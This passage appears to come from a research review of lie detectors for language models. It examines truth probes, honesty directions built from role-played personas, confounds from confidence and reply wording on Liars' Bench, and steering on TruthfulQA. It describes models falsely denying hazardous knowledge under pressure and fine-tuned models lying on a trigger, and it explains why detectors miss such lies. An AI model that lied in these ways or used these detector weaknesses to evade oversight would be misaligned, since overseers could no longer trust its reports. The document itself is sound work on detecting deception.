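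On ordinary questions, the activation classifier loses its advantage over P(True). For Qwen2-7B, P(True) had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard datasets covering science, common sense and fact checking. A simple classifier that compares an activation's distance to the average correct answer with its distance to the average incorrect one had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.97. A probe tested only on such questions could score just as well by tracking only the model's confidence.

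Misconceptions are useful for this test because a model can be confident in a false answer. However, Namjoo and colleagues found that the style of TruthfulQA's answers correlates with whether they are true. Probes trained on these answers can learn to rely on negation, which would help them predict truth better than the model's confidence does, without detecting truth itself. *The Confidence Manifold* rules out answer length as an explanation (a probe that used only length had an AUROC of 0.54), and its probe still worked on unseen paraphrases. But paraphrases of "No, nothing happens" will probably also contain a negation, which the paper lists as something it does not address.

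If a probe trained on TruthfulQA had mainly learned the model's confidence, it should also transfer well to ordinary questions, where confidence is an excellent guide to correctness. For Qwen2-7B, the average AUROC of such a probe on the three standard datasets was only 0.66, the best of eight models but far below what P(True) achieved. This result counts equally against the confidence explanation and the idea that the probe had learned truth in general, and a probe that relied on TruthfulQA's style would fail in the same way. When the researchers trained on several datasets together and tested on one they had left out, the average for Qwen2-7B rose to 0.905.

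In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means directions from right and wrong answers, using 50 questions at a time. In two of three small models, the directions for general science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular to one another, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.15. If all three had mainly tracked one shared confidence direction, they should have overlapped more, but noise from such small samples also pushes cosine similarities towards zero.

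Their direction detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability, which measures how likely the model is to produce the answer word for word. Log-probability is a weak baseline because a correct answer can score low for being long or oddly phrased. A probe could therefore beat it while measuring only the model's confidence in the facts.

Studies with stronger baselines report smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added a model's hidden states (its activations) to a baseline that combined several signals from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed knowledge base, where the baseline was already nearly perfect, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. All four gains were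 statistically distinguishable from zero.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with features of the prompt, such as the question's category, as predictors of whether the model will answer correctly. Hidden states improved predictions by 2.4 percentage points overall but worsened them by 2.5 points on obscure questions, and both differences are within the noise. A probe for correctness may therefore detect little more than question difficulty, which is closely related to confidence.

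These results suggest that activations contain some information about truth beyond the model's confidence. The amount depends heavily on the questions and on how well the researchers measured confidence. The largest gains come from TruthfulQA, where style is also a plausible alternative explanation.

### Confident errors in the model's own answers

In most of the experiments above, the model judged claims or answers that someone else had written, but a lie detector has to work on what the model itself says. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had two models complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as ones about where a person was born, and sorted the errors by how the model arrived at them.

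To classify the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject of the sentence, for example "Barack Obama", and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it relied on something the model had learned about the subject. An example is giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, since the two often appear together in text. The remaining errors were unassociated, such as answering Portland for someone the model had learned nothing about. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

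Like correct answers, associated errors came with a concentrated next-token distribution, so the model was confident in them. Unassociated errors came with a flatter one. This table gives the AUROCs for telling each type of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
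| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. The probes' weak results on associated errors support this, although the best probe still outperformed the answer's probability by 0.20. That margin is about as large as the margins on TruthfulQA, and these short completions can vary much less in style.

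A test on a natural mix of errors would hide this weakness, because about 84% of LLaMA's errors were unassociated. If one probe had the AUROCs in the top row, its overall AUROC would be 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89. Anyone who saw only that figure would think the probe detects false answers well, when it mostly detects guesses.

Associated errors may be sincere. A model that confidently places Obama's birth in Chicago may well believe it, in which case an honesty direction ought to score the answer like a correct one. The overlap that Cheang and colleagues describe as a limitation of truth detectors is what one would expect from a representation of belief.

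Confident errors would be more telling on questions the model can answer correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in *HACK* by asking each general-knowledge question six times, once with the most likely answer and five times with random sampling. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. They then changed the text around the question, for example by adding a request for accuracy or imitating an unsure user. After these changes, between 3% and 14% of the known questions got a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful.

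Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. On average, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer had certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These confident errors are not just noise, because they recurred across different prompts more often than randomly chosen errors did.

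The word "certain" is too strong for some of these cases. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same phenomenon, gives an example where the threshold for the Mistral base model was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of its errors exceeded that. For the chat version of Mistral, however, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

The test for knowledge may also let in facts the model was slightly unsure of, since a model that gives the right answer 90% of the time has about a 53% chance of giving it six times in a row. The model's answer changes with harmless rewording, so it is debatable whether it has a stable belief at all. *HACK* calls these errors dishonest in the sense that they conflict with what the model knows, but nothing in the prompts gave the model a reason to lie.

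Even so, they make a good test set, because they include confident answers that conflict with what the model says at other times. Simhi and colleagues compared several ways of getting models to withhold wrong answers. Methods based on certainty performed well overall but much worse on the confident errors, while a linear probe on the activations did only slightly worse on them. This result is some of the best evidence that a probe can respond to more than uncertainty, since the errors are the model's own and the answers are short.

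### From correctness to lying

Almost all of these probes learned from labels for correctness, not lying. Only the honesty direction of Zou and colleagues, among those in this section, comes from instructions to be honest or dishonest, and none of the other studies tested such a direction on confident answers. Their results show that activations can contain information about truth beyond the model's confidence, but not that a direction built from instructions picks up that information or avoids picking up confidence.

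The two kinds of label also disagree about sincere errors. A correctness probe should flag a confident misconception, while an honesty direction should not. One therefore can't simply take an honesty direction and check whether it separates true from false among confident answers. If the answers are all sincere, success would mean that the direction tracks truth rather than honesty. The comparisons below would distinguish the possibilities:

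| If the direction tracks | Confident right against confident wrong answers, all sincere | Confident against unsure answers, all sincere | Confident lies against confident honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Same scores | Same scores | Different scores |
| Internal confidence | Same scores | Different scores | Same scores |
| Truth | Different scores | Different scores if confident answers are more often right | Different scores if the lies are false |

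Zou and colleagues' detector responded to hallucinations, but a detector of dishonesty should have ignored them if they were sincere. Testing it on the error types described by Cheang and colleagues would help to explain why it responded. If it responds to the unassociated errors but not the associated ones, it is probably following uncertainty or a related signal, such as whether the model recognises the subject. If it responds to both, it has probably learned something about truth.

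Lies could be easier to detect than errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. But the model's activations produce its decision to refuse a question or make up an answer, so they must carry some trace of that decision. The same argument seems to apply to a deliberate lie, although the trace need not fall along a single direction or look the same in every lie.

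Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, offer some evidence that a model's internal representation of the facts can persist when its output contradicts them. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, then applied a truth probe to false statements that the figures would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised these statements' scores by only 0.05. Although the model played the figures convincingly, the probe still placed the statements much nearer to false than its performance would suggest.

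A truth probe could then detect lies indirectly by flagging assertions that the model represents as false. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. They also scored the statements as text from the user, not as claims the model was making. A model that guesses honestly may represent its guess as probably false, so this detector needs the same check for uncertainty.

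That check requires care in choosing the honest replies. To lie about a fact, a model must have its own answer, so nearly all lies come from questions on which it is confident. Suppose a test has 100 lies, all on such questions, and 100 honest replies, 40 of them on questions where the model is unsure. A detector that flags low internal confidence would catch no lies and flag those 40 honest replies, giving an AUROC of 0.30. A detector that flags high confidence would reach 0.70 on the same data without measuring honesty. Removing the 40 honest replies where the model is unsure would bring both to 0.50.

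## Testing whether honesty scores follow the words "I don't know"

A model can use exactly the same sentence, such as "I don't know", to deny knowledge honestly or falsely. Comparing the two cases is therefore the cleanest way to test whether an honesty direction follows the wording of a reply. This requires a dataset in which models deny knowledge and researchers have established what the models know.

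### A dataset of denials and its shortcut

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models. One of its seven datasets, the Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, tests whether a model admits to knowing something dangerous. In an example from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the user announces a cyber-attack on the government, shows Llama a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge, and asks only whether it knows the answer. Llama replies that it does not.

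The benchmark's creators also asked each model the questions in a neutral setting. A model that denies knowing the answer under pressure is counted as lying if it showed a settled belief in the neutral setting, and as honest otherwise. A truthful claim to know the answer also counts as honest. The transcript alone doesn't show whether a denial is a lie. According to Al Zami and colleagues, a language model that judged transcripts was the benchmark's strongest detector overall, but it could not detect these lies.

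The dataset nevertheless has a shortcut. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flags every denial catches 89.9% of the lies and correctly passes 93.25% of the honest replies. For a yes-or-no rule like this, the AUROC is the average of those two shares, which is 0.916. The counts that Goyal and colleagues give for the other models produce very different baselines:

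| Model | Denials among lies | Denials among honest replies | AUROC of flagging every denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 125 of 139 | 135 of 2,000 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 540 of 571 | 47 of 2,000 | 0.961 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 697 of 697 | 1,073 of 1,661 | 0.677 |

Goyal and colleagues trained probes on a different kind of lie, where the system prompt told the model to deceive. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Qwen, which is worse than the rule on that model, though it would be impressive on Mistral. When they tested the probes on denials only, the AUROC fell to 0.624 on Qwen, barely changed on Mistral (0.678 to 0.689), and rose on Llama (0.559 to 0.623). The probes had scored much higher on Qwen than on the other two models, but most of that advantage disappeared once every reply was a denial.

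### Why some honesty directions rank the lies backwards

Al Zami and colleagues built their directions from role-play. They subtracted the average activation for honest characters from the average for deceptive ones, so a higher score means more deceptive. Their "published contrast" uses characters from earlier work by Mahadik and Skapars. Eight are deceptive, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven are honest, such as a fact checker and a whistleblower.

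At layer 20 of Llama's 80 layers, the layer Liars' Bench uses for its own probes, the published contrast had an AUROC of 0.148 on the knowledge-report dataset. The benchmark's probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions like those of Zou and colleagues, had an AUROC of 0.12. Both usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

Wording could explain both results. A detector that scored every denial as honest would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.916 = 0.084 on this dataset, which is close to both. The published deceptive characters lie by controlling what they disclose, so they may sound more confident than someone who admits ignorance. A direction built from them could then score a flat "Yes" as deceptive and "I don't know" as honest.

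The activations may still contain the relevant information despite the low AUROC, as with Jayabahu's reversed probes. Flipping the sign of the benchmark's probe would raise its AUROC from 0.12 to 0.88, but flagging every denial does better.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) offer a different explanation in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained five kinds of probe on direct fabrications and tested them at two depths in Mistral. On the knowledge-report dataset, the AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19. They call this "anti-transfer" and suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of hazardous knowledge.

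Wording alone would not produce AUROCs this low on Mistral. Because 65% of its honest replies are also denials, a detector that scored every claim to know as more deceptive than every denial, and ranked the denials at random, would have an AUROC of about 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.32. To reach 0.19 or below, a probe must also tend to rank false denials as more honest than honest ones, with an AUROC among the denials of at most 0.19 / 0.65 ≈ 0.29. These figures assume that Moustafa and colleagues used the replies that Goyal and colleagues counted. The probes therefore seem to have responded to something besides the difference between a denial and a claim to know, which could be anti-transfer or a difference between the questions.

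### From 0.91 to 0.72

To improve on the published contrast, Al Zami and colleagues added ten characters. Four of them deny knowledge they have, such as a witness faking amnesia and someone posing as a novice. The other six are honest. Three of these don't know the answer and say so, and three know it and give it. The knowledge-denial contrast subtracts the honest six from the deceptive four. The extended contrast adds all ten to the published characters.

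At layer 40, the middle of the model, the knowledge-denial contrast had an AUROC of 0.919 on the knowledge-report dataset and the extended contrast 0.912. The knowledge-denial contrast also did well as a practical detector. With the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.910, the average of the share of lies it flagged and the share of honest replies it passed. The results for each type of reply are much less encouraging:

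| Reply | Number | Share flagged as lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 139 | 88% |
| Honest denials of knowledge | 135 | 95% |
| Honest claims to know | 1,865 | 0% |

The contrast flagged about 122 lies and 128 honest denials as deceptive, so more than half of its flags were wrong. Its balanced accuracy stayed high because honest denials make up only 7% of the honest replies. The difference of means probably still contains the wording of a denial, because all four deceptive characters deny knowledge but only three of the six honest ones do.

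On the 78 lies and 112 honest denials that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the AUROC fell to 0.712 for the knowledge-denial contrast and 0.721 for the extended contrast. The published contrast had an AUROC of 0.715, and the random band reached 0.733. None of the three contrasts exceeded 0.724 from layer 32 to layer 72, and they rose above the band only at the last two layers tested.

An AUROC of 0.72 is inside the random band, which extends above 0.73, so this test can't distinguish a contrast with that score from a random direction. With samples of this size, noise alone would keep about 95% of AUROCs within 0.08 of 0.5. The random band is much wider than that, so the two groups of replies must differ along some of the axes on which the activations vary most. Since the replies are identical, the differences must come from the questions or from what the model knows about them. A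 random direction that overlaps with one of these axes will rank the lies well above or well below the honest denials, depending on its sign. The persona contrasts may do well for the same reason, though a result inside the band doesn't rule out that a direction has some information about lying.

On the full dataset, the band at layer 40 reached 0.926, presumably because claims to know and denials differ so much in their activations that many random directions separate them. The extended contrast's 0.912 is inside this band too. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so the band should extend about as far below 0.5 as above it, to roughly 0.07. If the band is similarly wide at layer 20, chance would also be enough to explain the reversed rankings there.

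The persona contrasts do detect other lies. The extended contrast averaged 0.899 over five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained at the same layer on honest and dishonest instructions. On a separate collection of Llama's lies, the two scored about the same, at 0.977 and 0.971. But this success may not depend on honesty. Al Zami and colleagues also built a contrast between sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes man, and blunt ones, such as a critic. None of these characters is deceptive by design, yet the contrast averaged 0.936 over the test sets other than the knowledge-report dataset, against 0.917 for the extended contrast. On the knowledge-report dataset, its AUROC was 0.167.

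### A direction built from one scripted denial

Al Zami and colleagues built another direction, the knowledge direction, without any role-play or lies. They had an AI assistant write 60 general questions that the model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, about private, unrecorded details of real places. They placed each question in the template of the knowledge-report dataset and paired it with two prewritten model replies, "I do not know the answer." and "I don't know the answer to the question.", which gave 240 activations in total. They then subtracted the average activation after the unanswerable questions from the average after the answerable ones. Both sets contain the same replies, so the difference can't come from the replies' words.

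On Llama's identical denials, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.793, above the band's upper edge of 0.733. The 95% interval, which accounts for the small number of replies, runs from 0.728 to 0.852, so its lower end is just below that edge. Its AUROC was above the band at 15 of the 16 layers tested. A second version, built from newly written questions, reached 0.796. On all denials, whose wording varies, the knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.728, practically at the band's edge.

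A direction built from fixed replies can still respond to wording later. Al Zami and colleagues measured this with a wording direction, which is the average activation for scripted denials minus the average for scripted claims to know. Removing the knowledge direction's overlap with the wording direction lowered its AUROC from 0.865 to 0.349 on the full dataset, but only from 0.793 to 0.792 on the identical denials.

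On Llama, a simpler direction, the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, did nearly as well as the knowledge direction. Its AUROC on the identical denials was 0.779, which was also above the band and not significantly different from the knowledge direction's. This suggests that a probe trained with the method of Zou and colleagues can respond to more than the words of a denial. On all of Llama's denials, however, its AUROC was only 0.593, well inside the band.

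### Results on four models

Al Zami and colleagues repeated the test at the middle layer of three more models. For Qwen, they rebuilt a set of identical replies from the benchmark's raw files. The published dataset leaves out Gemma because it told fewer than 100 lies, so they also rebuilt a set for Gemma. The replies in that set share an opening sentence.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
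| Lies / honest denials | 78 / 112 | 494 / 729 | 435 / 128 | 34 / 85 |
| Published contrast | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.504 | 0.484 |
| Knowledge-denial contrast | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| Extended contrast | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.518 | 0.624 |
| Probe trained on instructions | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.481 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Upper edge of random band | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |

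The knowledge direction scored well above the band on Mistral, just above it on Qwen, and not above it on Gemma. On the slightly larger set of all Gemma's denials, its AUROC was 0.378, so it tended to rank honest denials as more deceptive than lies. Both Gemma results are imprecise because they are based on only 34 or 35 lies.

Mistral is the clearest exception to the finding that persona contrasts follow wording. Its published contrast reaches 0.784, above the band's upper limit of 0.755, on by far the largest sample. But its knowledge-denial contrast falls inside the band and, at the benchmark's threshold, flags 99.8% of the honest denials.

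Chance alone would rarely produce the whole pattern. If the three persona contrasts were no better than random directions, each result would have a 2.5% chance of exceeding the upper edge, and an average of 0.3 of the 12 results would exceed it. Three did, although two of them were within 0.005 of the edge, and contrasts for the same model share many characters, so their results are not independent. Persona contrasts may therefore contain a weak signal besides wording in some models.

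The results for Qwen could reflect poor role-play, since a judge model rated only 28% of it as fully in character, compared with 69% for Llama. Al Zami and colleagues found prompts that raised Qwen's share to 69%, but the extended contrast still did worse than ordinary probes across the benchmark, mainly because of the knowledge-report dataset.

### What still differs when the words are the same

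Even when the denials are worded identically, the lies follow questions on which the model had a settled belief, and the honest denials follow questions on which it showed none. If the two groups of questions also differ in topic or difficulty, a direction could separate the lies from the honest denials by topic or difficulty. The same problem affects how the knowledge direction is built. A simple text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in the second set, even though its questions came in matched pairs.

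The test can't separate lying from internal confidence either, so a direction that simply scored confident states as deceptive would pass. This is a particular concern for the knowledge direction, which comes from comparing questions the model can answer with questions it can't. That comparison includes no honest replies to the answerable questions.

Al Zami and colleagues also designed the ten characters and the knowledge direction after seeing other directions fail on this dataset, so their test on it was not blind. They then tried the knowledge direction on another part of Liars' Bench, in which models were fine-tuned to conceal a user's gender. Here too, both the lies and the honest replies are denials. The direction's AUROC was 0.861 on Llama, against a band of 0.824, but 0.440 on Mistral, against 0.765. When they rebuilt the Llama direction without the benchmark's template, its AUROC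 fell inside the band, though it kept its advantage on the identical denials (0.794).

Combining evidence from wording and knowledge still produces a weak detector. Al Zami and colleagues added the scores of the extended contrast and the knowledge direction, and the sum averaged 0.906 over Llama's five datasets. But with a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, it caught only 38% of the lies.

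### Other ways to control the words

Some researchers measure the activation only at a fixed word after the reply. They ask the model "Was your last response deceptive?" and write "No" as its answer. The activation can still carry information about the earlier reply, so this doesn't fully control for the reply's wording. When Al Zami and colleagues scored the knowledge-report dataset this way at layer 20, the AUROC of the extended contrast fell from 0.882 to 0.190. Cooney and colleagues train a probe on the model's own yes-or-no answer to a similar question. Their training data includes lies the model then admits and lies it then denies, so "no" can follow a lie as well as an honest reply.

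Jayabahu controls both the reply and the question more tightly in one version of the secret-bit game. Each prompt randomly assigns two letters to the two possible values, for example L for 0 and K for 1, so the same letter is true on some trials and false on others. The prompts for allies and rivals differ by a single word. In a Mistral model, separate probes decoded the true value perfectly and the prescribed letter with an AUROC of 0.975. However, the prompt states the true value, so the true-value probe may only be detecting a copy of it.

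Fine-tuned models offer another way to compare lies and honest replies that use the same words. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a Liars' Bench setting in which models answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a certain kind of greeting. The trigger, however, is visible in the text. When Al Zami and colleagues fed these transcripts to the original Llama, which had not learned to lie in response to the trigger, the knowledge direction still separated lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.937.

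Another method, from *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), does not use the model's reply. It presents a question with candidate answers and uses the model's internal states to identify which one the model recognises as correct. Across eight models, this method found the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for items outside the models' knowledge. Recognition stayed high when a model concealed an answer and dropped when unlearning had removed the knowledge. If a model outputs "I don't know", high recognition would suggest that the denial is false.

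None of these tests varies hedging alone. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Confidently Deceptive*, where they ask models for false answers whose delivery is plain, honest-sounding or as certain as possible. Each model also reports how likely its answer is to be true (belief) and how firmly it could defend it (commitment). Asking for a false answer lowered reported belief more than commitment, while asking for persuasive delivery could raise commitment. The study used these reports rather than activations, but one could score the same replies with an honesty direction to see how much delivery affects the score.

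Scripting the flat and hedged lies about Sydney as replies to the same question would give even finer control. But the model does not generate a scripted reply itself, so the reply may lack whatever normally accompanies a decision to lie.

### A procedure to copy

The following steps adapt the method of Al Zami and colleagues to other honesty directions.

1. Calculate what the words alone can achieve. Flag every reply that denies knowledge and average the share of lies flagged with the share of honest replies passed. A direction that does no better than this on the full dataset has not shown that it detects anything else.
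2. Keep only lies and honest denials with exactly the same text, and check that there are enough of each. With *m* lies and *n* honest denials, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard deviation of about √((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)). This is 0.017 for the Mistral sample, 0.043 for Llama and 0.059 for Gemma. If the data contain too few identical replies, write the same denial after questions the model can and can't answer.
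3. Choose the layer in advance and score the remaining replies with the direction and with 1,000 random ones. To make a random direction, draw each entry from a normal distribution and scale the vector to length one. Compare the direction's AUROC with the middle 95% of the random AUROCs instead of with 0.5. A new set of random directions can move the edge by about 0.01, so treat differences smaller than that as ties.
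4. For a persona direction, also build contrasts between randomly grouped characters. Al Zami and colleagues found that these reached 0.938 on the full knowledge-report dataset at the top of their 95% range, higher than the extended contrast's 0.912.
5. Train a text classifier on the questions without the replies. If it can tell which questions led to lies, the direction may be doing the same. For a fine-tuned model, run the transcripts through the original model as well, since a direction that works equally well there is not detecting the fine-tuned model's intention to lie.
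6. Set a threshold on unrelated data and report separately how many lies, honest denials and honest claims to know the direction flags. On Llama's full dataset, the probe trained on instructions had an AUROC of 0.936 at layer 40, but it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

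## Testing whether steering produces honest answers or hedged ones

Steering a model along an honesty direction might stop it from lying either by making it say what it believes or by making it avoid a definite answer. Many published scores reward both, so interpreting a result requires knowing how the score treats noncommittal replies.

### How abstaining raises a truthfulness score

On TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative, because it doesn't answer the question. Li and colleagues used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models to judge both properties. They then multiplied the share of true replies by the share of informative ones to get a combined score.

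A model can still raise this product by abstaining sometimes. Suppose it says "I have no comment" to half the questions and answers the other half falsely. Half its replies count as true and the other half as informative, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, although no reply is both.

If a model that always answers and is right a share *t* of the time starts abstaining on a random share *a* of the questions, its truth rate rises to *a* + (1 − *a*)*t* and its informativeness falls to 1 − *a*. The combined score is the product, (1 − *a*)(*a* + (1 − *a*)*t*). When *t* is below 50%, this score rises with *a*, peaks at 1/(4(1 − *t*)) when half of all replies are true, and then falls. For *t* = 32%, close to LLaMA-7B's rate, the peak is 37%, which the model reaches by abstaining on about a quarter of the questions. A five-point gain or an inverted-U curve is therefore possible even if none of the model's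 answers improve.

### Stronger steering and "no comment"

Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads α standard deviations along each head's truthful direction at every token. As they increased α and the number of heads, the combined score rose and then fell. They also counted how often the model replied "I have no comment", and found that stronger steering made the model more truthful but also made this reply more frequent. This is unsurprising, since the true examples used to find the directions include that reply.

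They report truth and the combined score, so informativeness can be calculated by dividing the combined score by truth. The table shows percentages before and after steering for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two models fine-tuned from it to follow instructions. The last column estimates how often the informative replies were true, assuming that every uninformative reply counted as true.

| Model | True | True × informative | Informative | True among informative replies |
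|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 97 → 94 | 29 → 41 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 99 → 98 | 32 → 66 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 93 → 84 | 52 → 86 |

Steering made Vicuna abstain noticeably more but hardly increased Alpaca's abstention, so steering towards truthfulness doesn't always make a model abstain more. Part of the difference may come from how strongly steering affected each model. KL divergence, which here measures how much steering changes the next-token predictions, was 1.41 for Vicuna and 0.61 for Alpaca.

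Even for Vicuna, abstention explains only part of the gain. True answers rose by 33 points and uninformative answers by 9, so on the same assumption about 24 points came from informative answers that were now true.

When Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train LLaMA-7B on true and false answers from 5% of the questions, truth rose from 31.6% to 47.1%, but informativeness fell to 77%. Most of this gain could be due to abstention, because the original model would have reached about 46% truth if it had abstained at random until its informativeness was that low. Steering with the same amount of data raised truth slightly more, to 49.1%, and kept informativeness at 89%.

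But informativeness doesn't measure hedging. "It's probably Canberra, but I can't be sure" tries to answer the question, so it should count as both true and informative. A steered model could hedge every answer and still score near 100% on both. Li and colleagues say their steering did not drastically change the text's style, which makes widespread hedging less likely. A count of hedge words before and after steering would be better evidence.

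Steering LLaMA-7B along random directions raised the share of true answers only from 31.6% to 32.3%, compared with 45.1% for the difference-of-means direction at the same α of 20. Evidently, a push of 20 standard deviations in an arbitrary direction is not enough to produce the larger gain. But the random push also changed the model's output much less, with a KL divergence of 0.02 against 0.27. A fairer control would strengthen the random push until the KL divergences matched.

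### Later results on TruthfulQA

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared several steering methods on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues' method raised truthfulness from 66.8% to 94.5% but lowered informativeness from 99.5% to 80.6%. The combined score still rose from 66.5% to 76.1%.

Contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference of means to the residual stream, did much worse. Truth rose to 71.6% but informativeness fell to 83.8%, so the combined score dropped to 60.0%. If all uninformative replies counted as true, 66% of the informative ones were true, compared with 67% before steering, and random abstention would have produced the same small gain in truth. That assumption may be wrong, because steering can also garble text, and a judge might mark a garbled reply as both uninformative and false. In that case the informative replies did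 improve.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the strength and number of heads in their own method, which steers only some replies. As both increased, truthfulness and multiple-choice accuracy kept rising, but informativeness fell, and the combined score peaked at an intermediate setting. Choosing the strength by multiple-choice accuracy would therefore make written replies less informative. Cheng and colleagues suggest that stronger steering makes the model encode more truthfulness and so prefer safe answers. A simpler possibility is that the direction reflects caution as well as truth, because TruthfulQA labels cautious answers as true.

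A more recent method shows that large gains in truth need not cost much informativeness. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, set a target for the activation's score along the direction at each layer. They then used a linear approximation of the layers to calculate small pushes that would keep the score near its targets. Their results on four models, in percent before and after steering, include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects:

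| Model | True | Informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.6 → 73.2 | 96.1 → 92.7 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.4 → 65.8 | 97.4 → 96.7 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 55.2 → 80.8 | 96.4 → 94.4 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.0 → 86.8 | 97.0 → 97.6 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

Informativeness stayed above 96% on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen2.5-32B, it rose slightly while truthfulness improved by 30 points, so more frequent abstention can't explain that gain.

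However, the same model lost seven points on MMLU. If steering had only made it more likely to output what it had learned, its MMLU score should not have fallen. Steering may have slightly damaged the model, or the direction may fit TruthfulQA better than it fits truth in general. A quarter of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, so a tendency to contradict the question would raise the score there but not on MMLU.

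### What multiple-choice tests can show

In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model writes no answer and is scored only on the probabilities it gives to the listed ones. When Li and colleagues steered the models, accuracy rose from 25.7% to 28.8% for LLaMA-7B, from 27.8% to 31.9% for Alpaca, and from 33.3% to 38.9% for Vicuna. A tendency to abstain can directly raise these figures only on questions where "I have no comment" is the correct option.

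Li and colleagues also tested the TruthfulQA directions on other datasets. In a set of questions that people had typed into Google, each true answer was paired with one plausible falsehood written by GPT-4. Steering raised accuracy on these questions from 46.6% to 51.3%, or from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia questions and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. Steering evidently does something useful besides encouraging abstention, although the effect is modest.

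Zou and colleagues report an improvement of 18.1 percentage points over the standard accuracy on TruthfulQA, which they attribute to greater honesty. A multiple-choice test can show that steering moves probability from false sentences to true ones, but not whether the model already believed the true ones. Correcting a misconception the model sincerely held makes it more truthful, not more honest. Steering towards negation would also favour the true answers.

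Steering can improve a model's choices between listed answers without improving its written replies. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the steering that lowered informativeness by 19 points also raised multiple-choice accuracy from 33.4% to 38.3%. Someone who saw only the accuracy result would not know that the model had begun to give so many empty replies.

Other choice tests are further removed from honesty. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trained a steering method on prompts that differed in the words "honest" and "dishonest", then tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas, such as whether a white lie is acceptable to avoid blame, in which honesty conflicts with other values. This measures whether steering changes the model's advice about honesty, but a model could recommend honesty in every dilemma and still say things it doesn't believe.

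### Fewer lies on MASK

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark comes closer to testing honesty, because it compares what a model says under pressure with what it believes. It sorts the outcomes into honest statements, lies, and a third group that contains both evasions, such as "some people say", and cases where the model showed no consistent belief.

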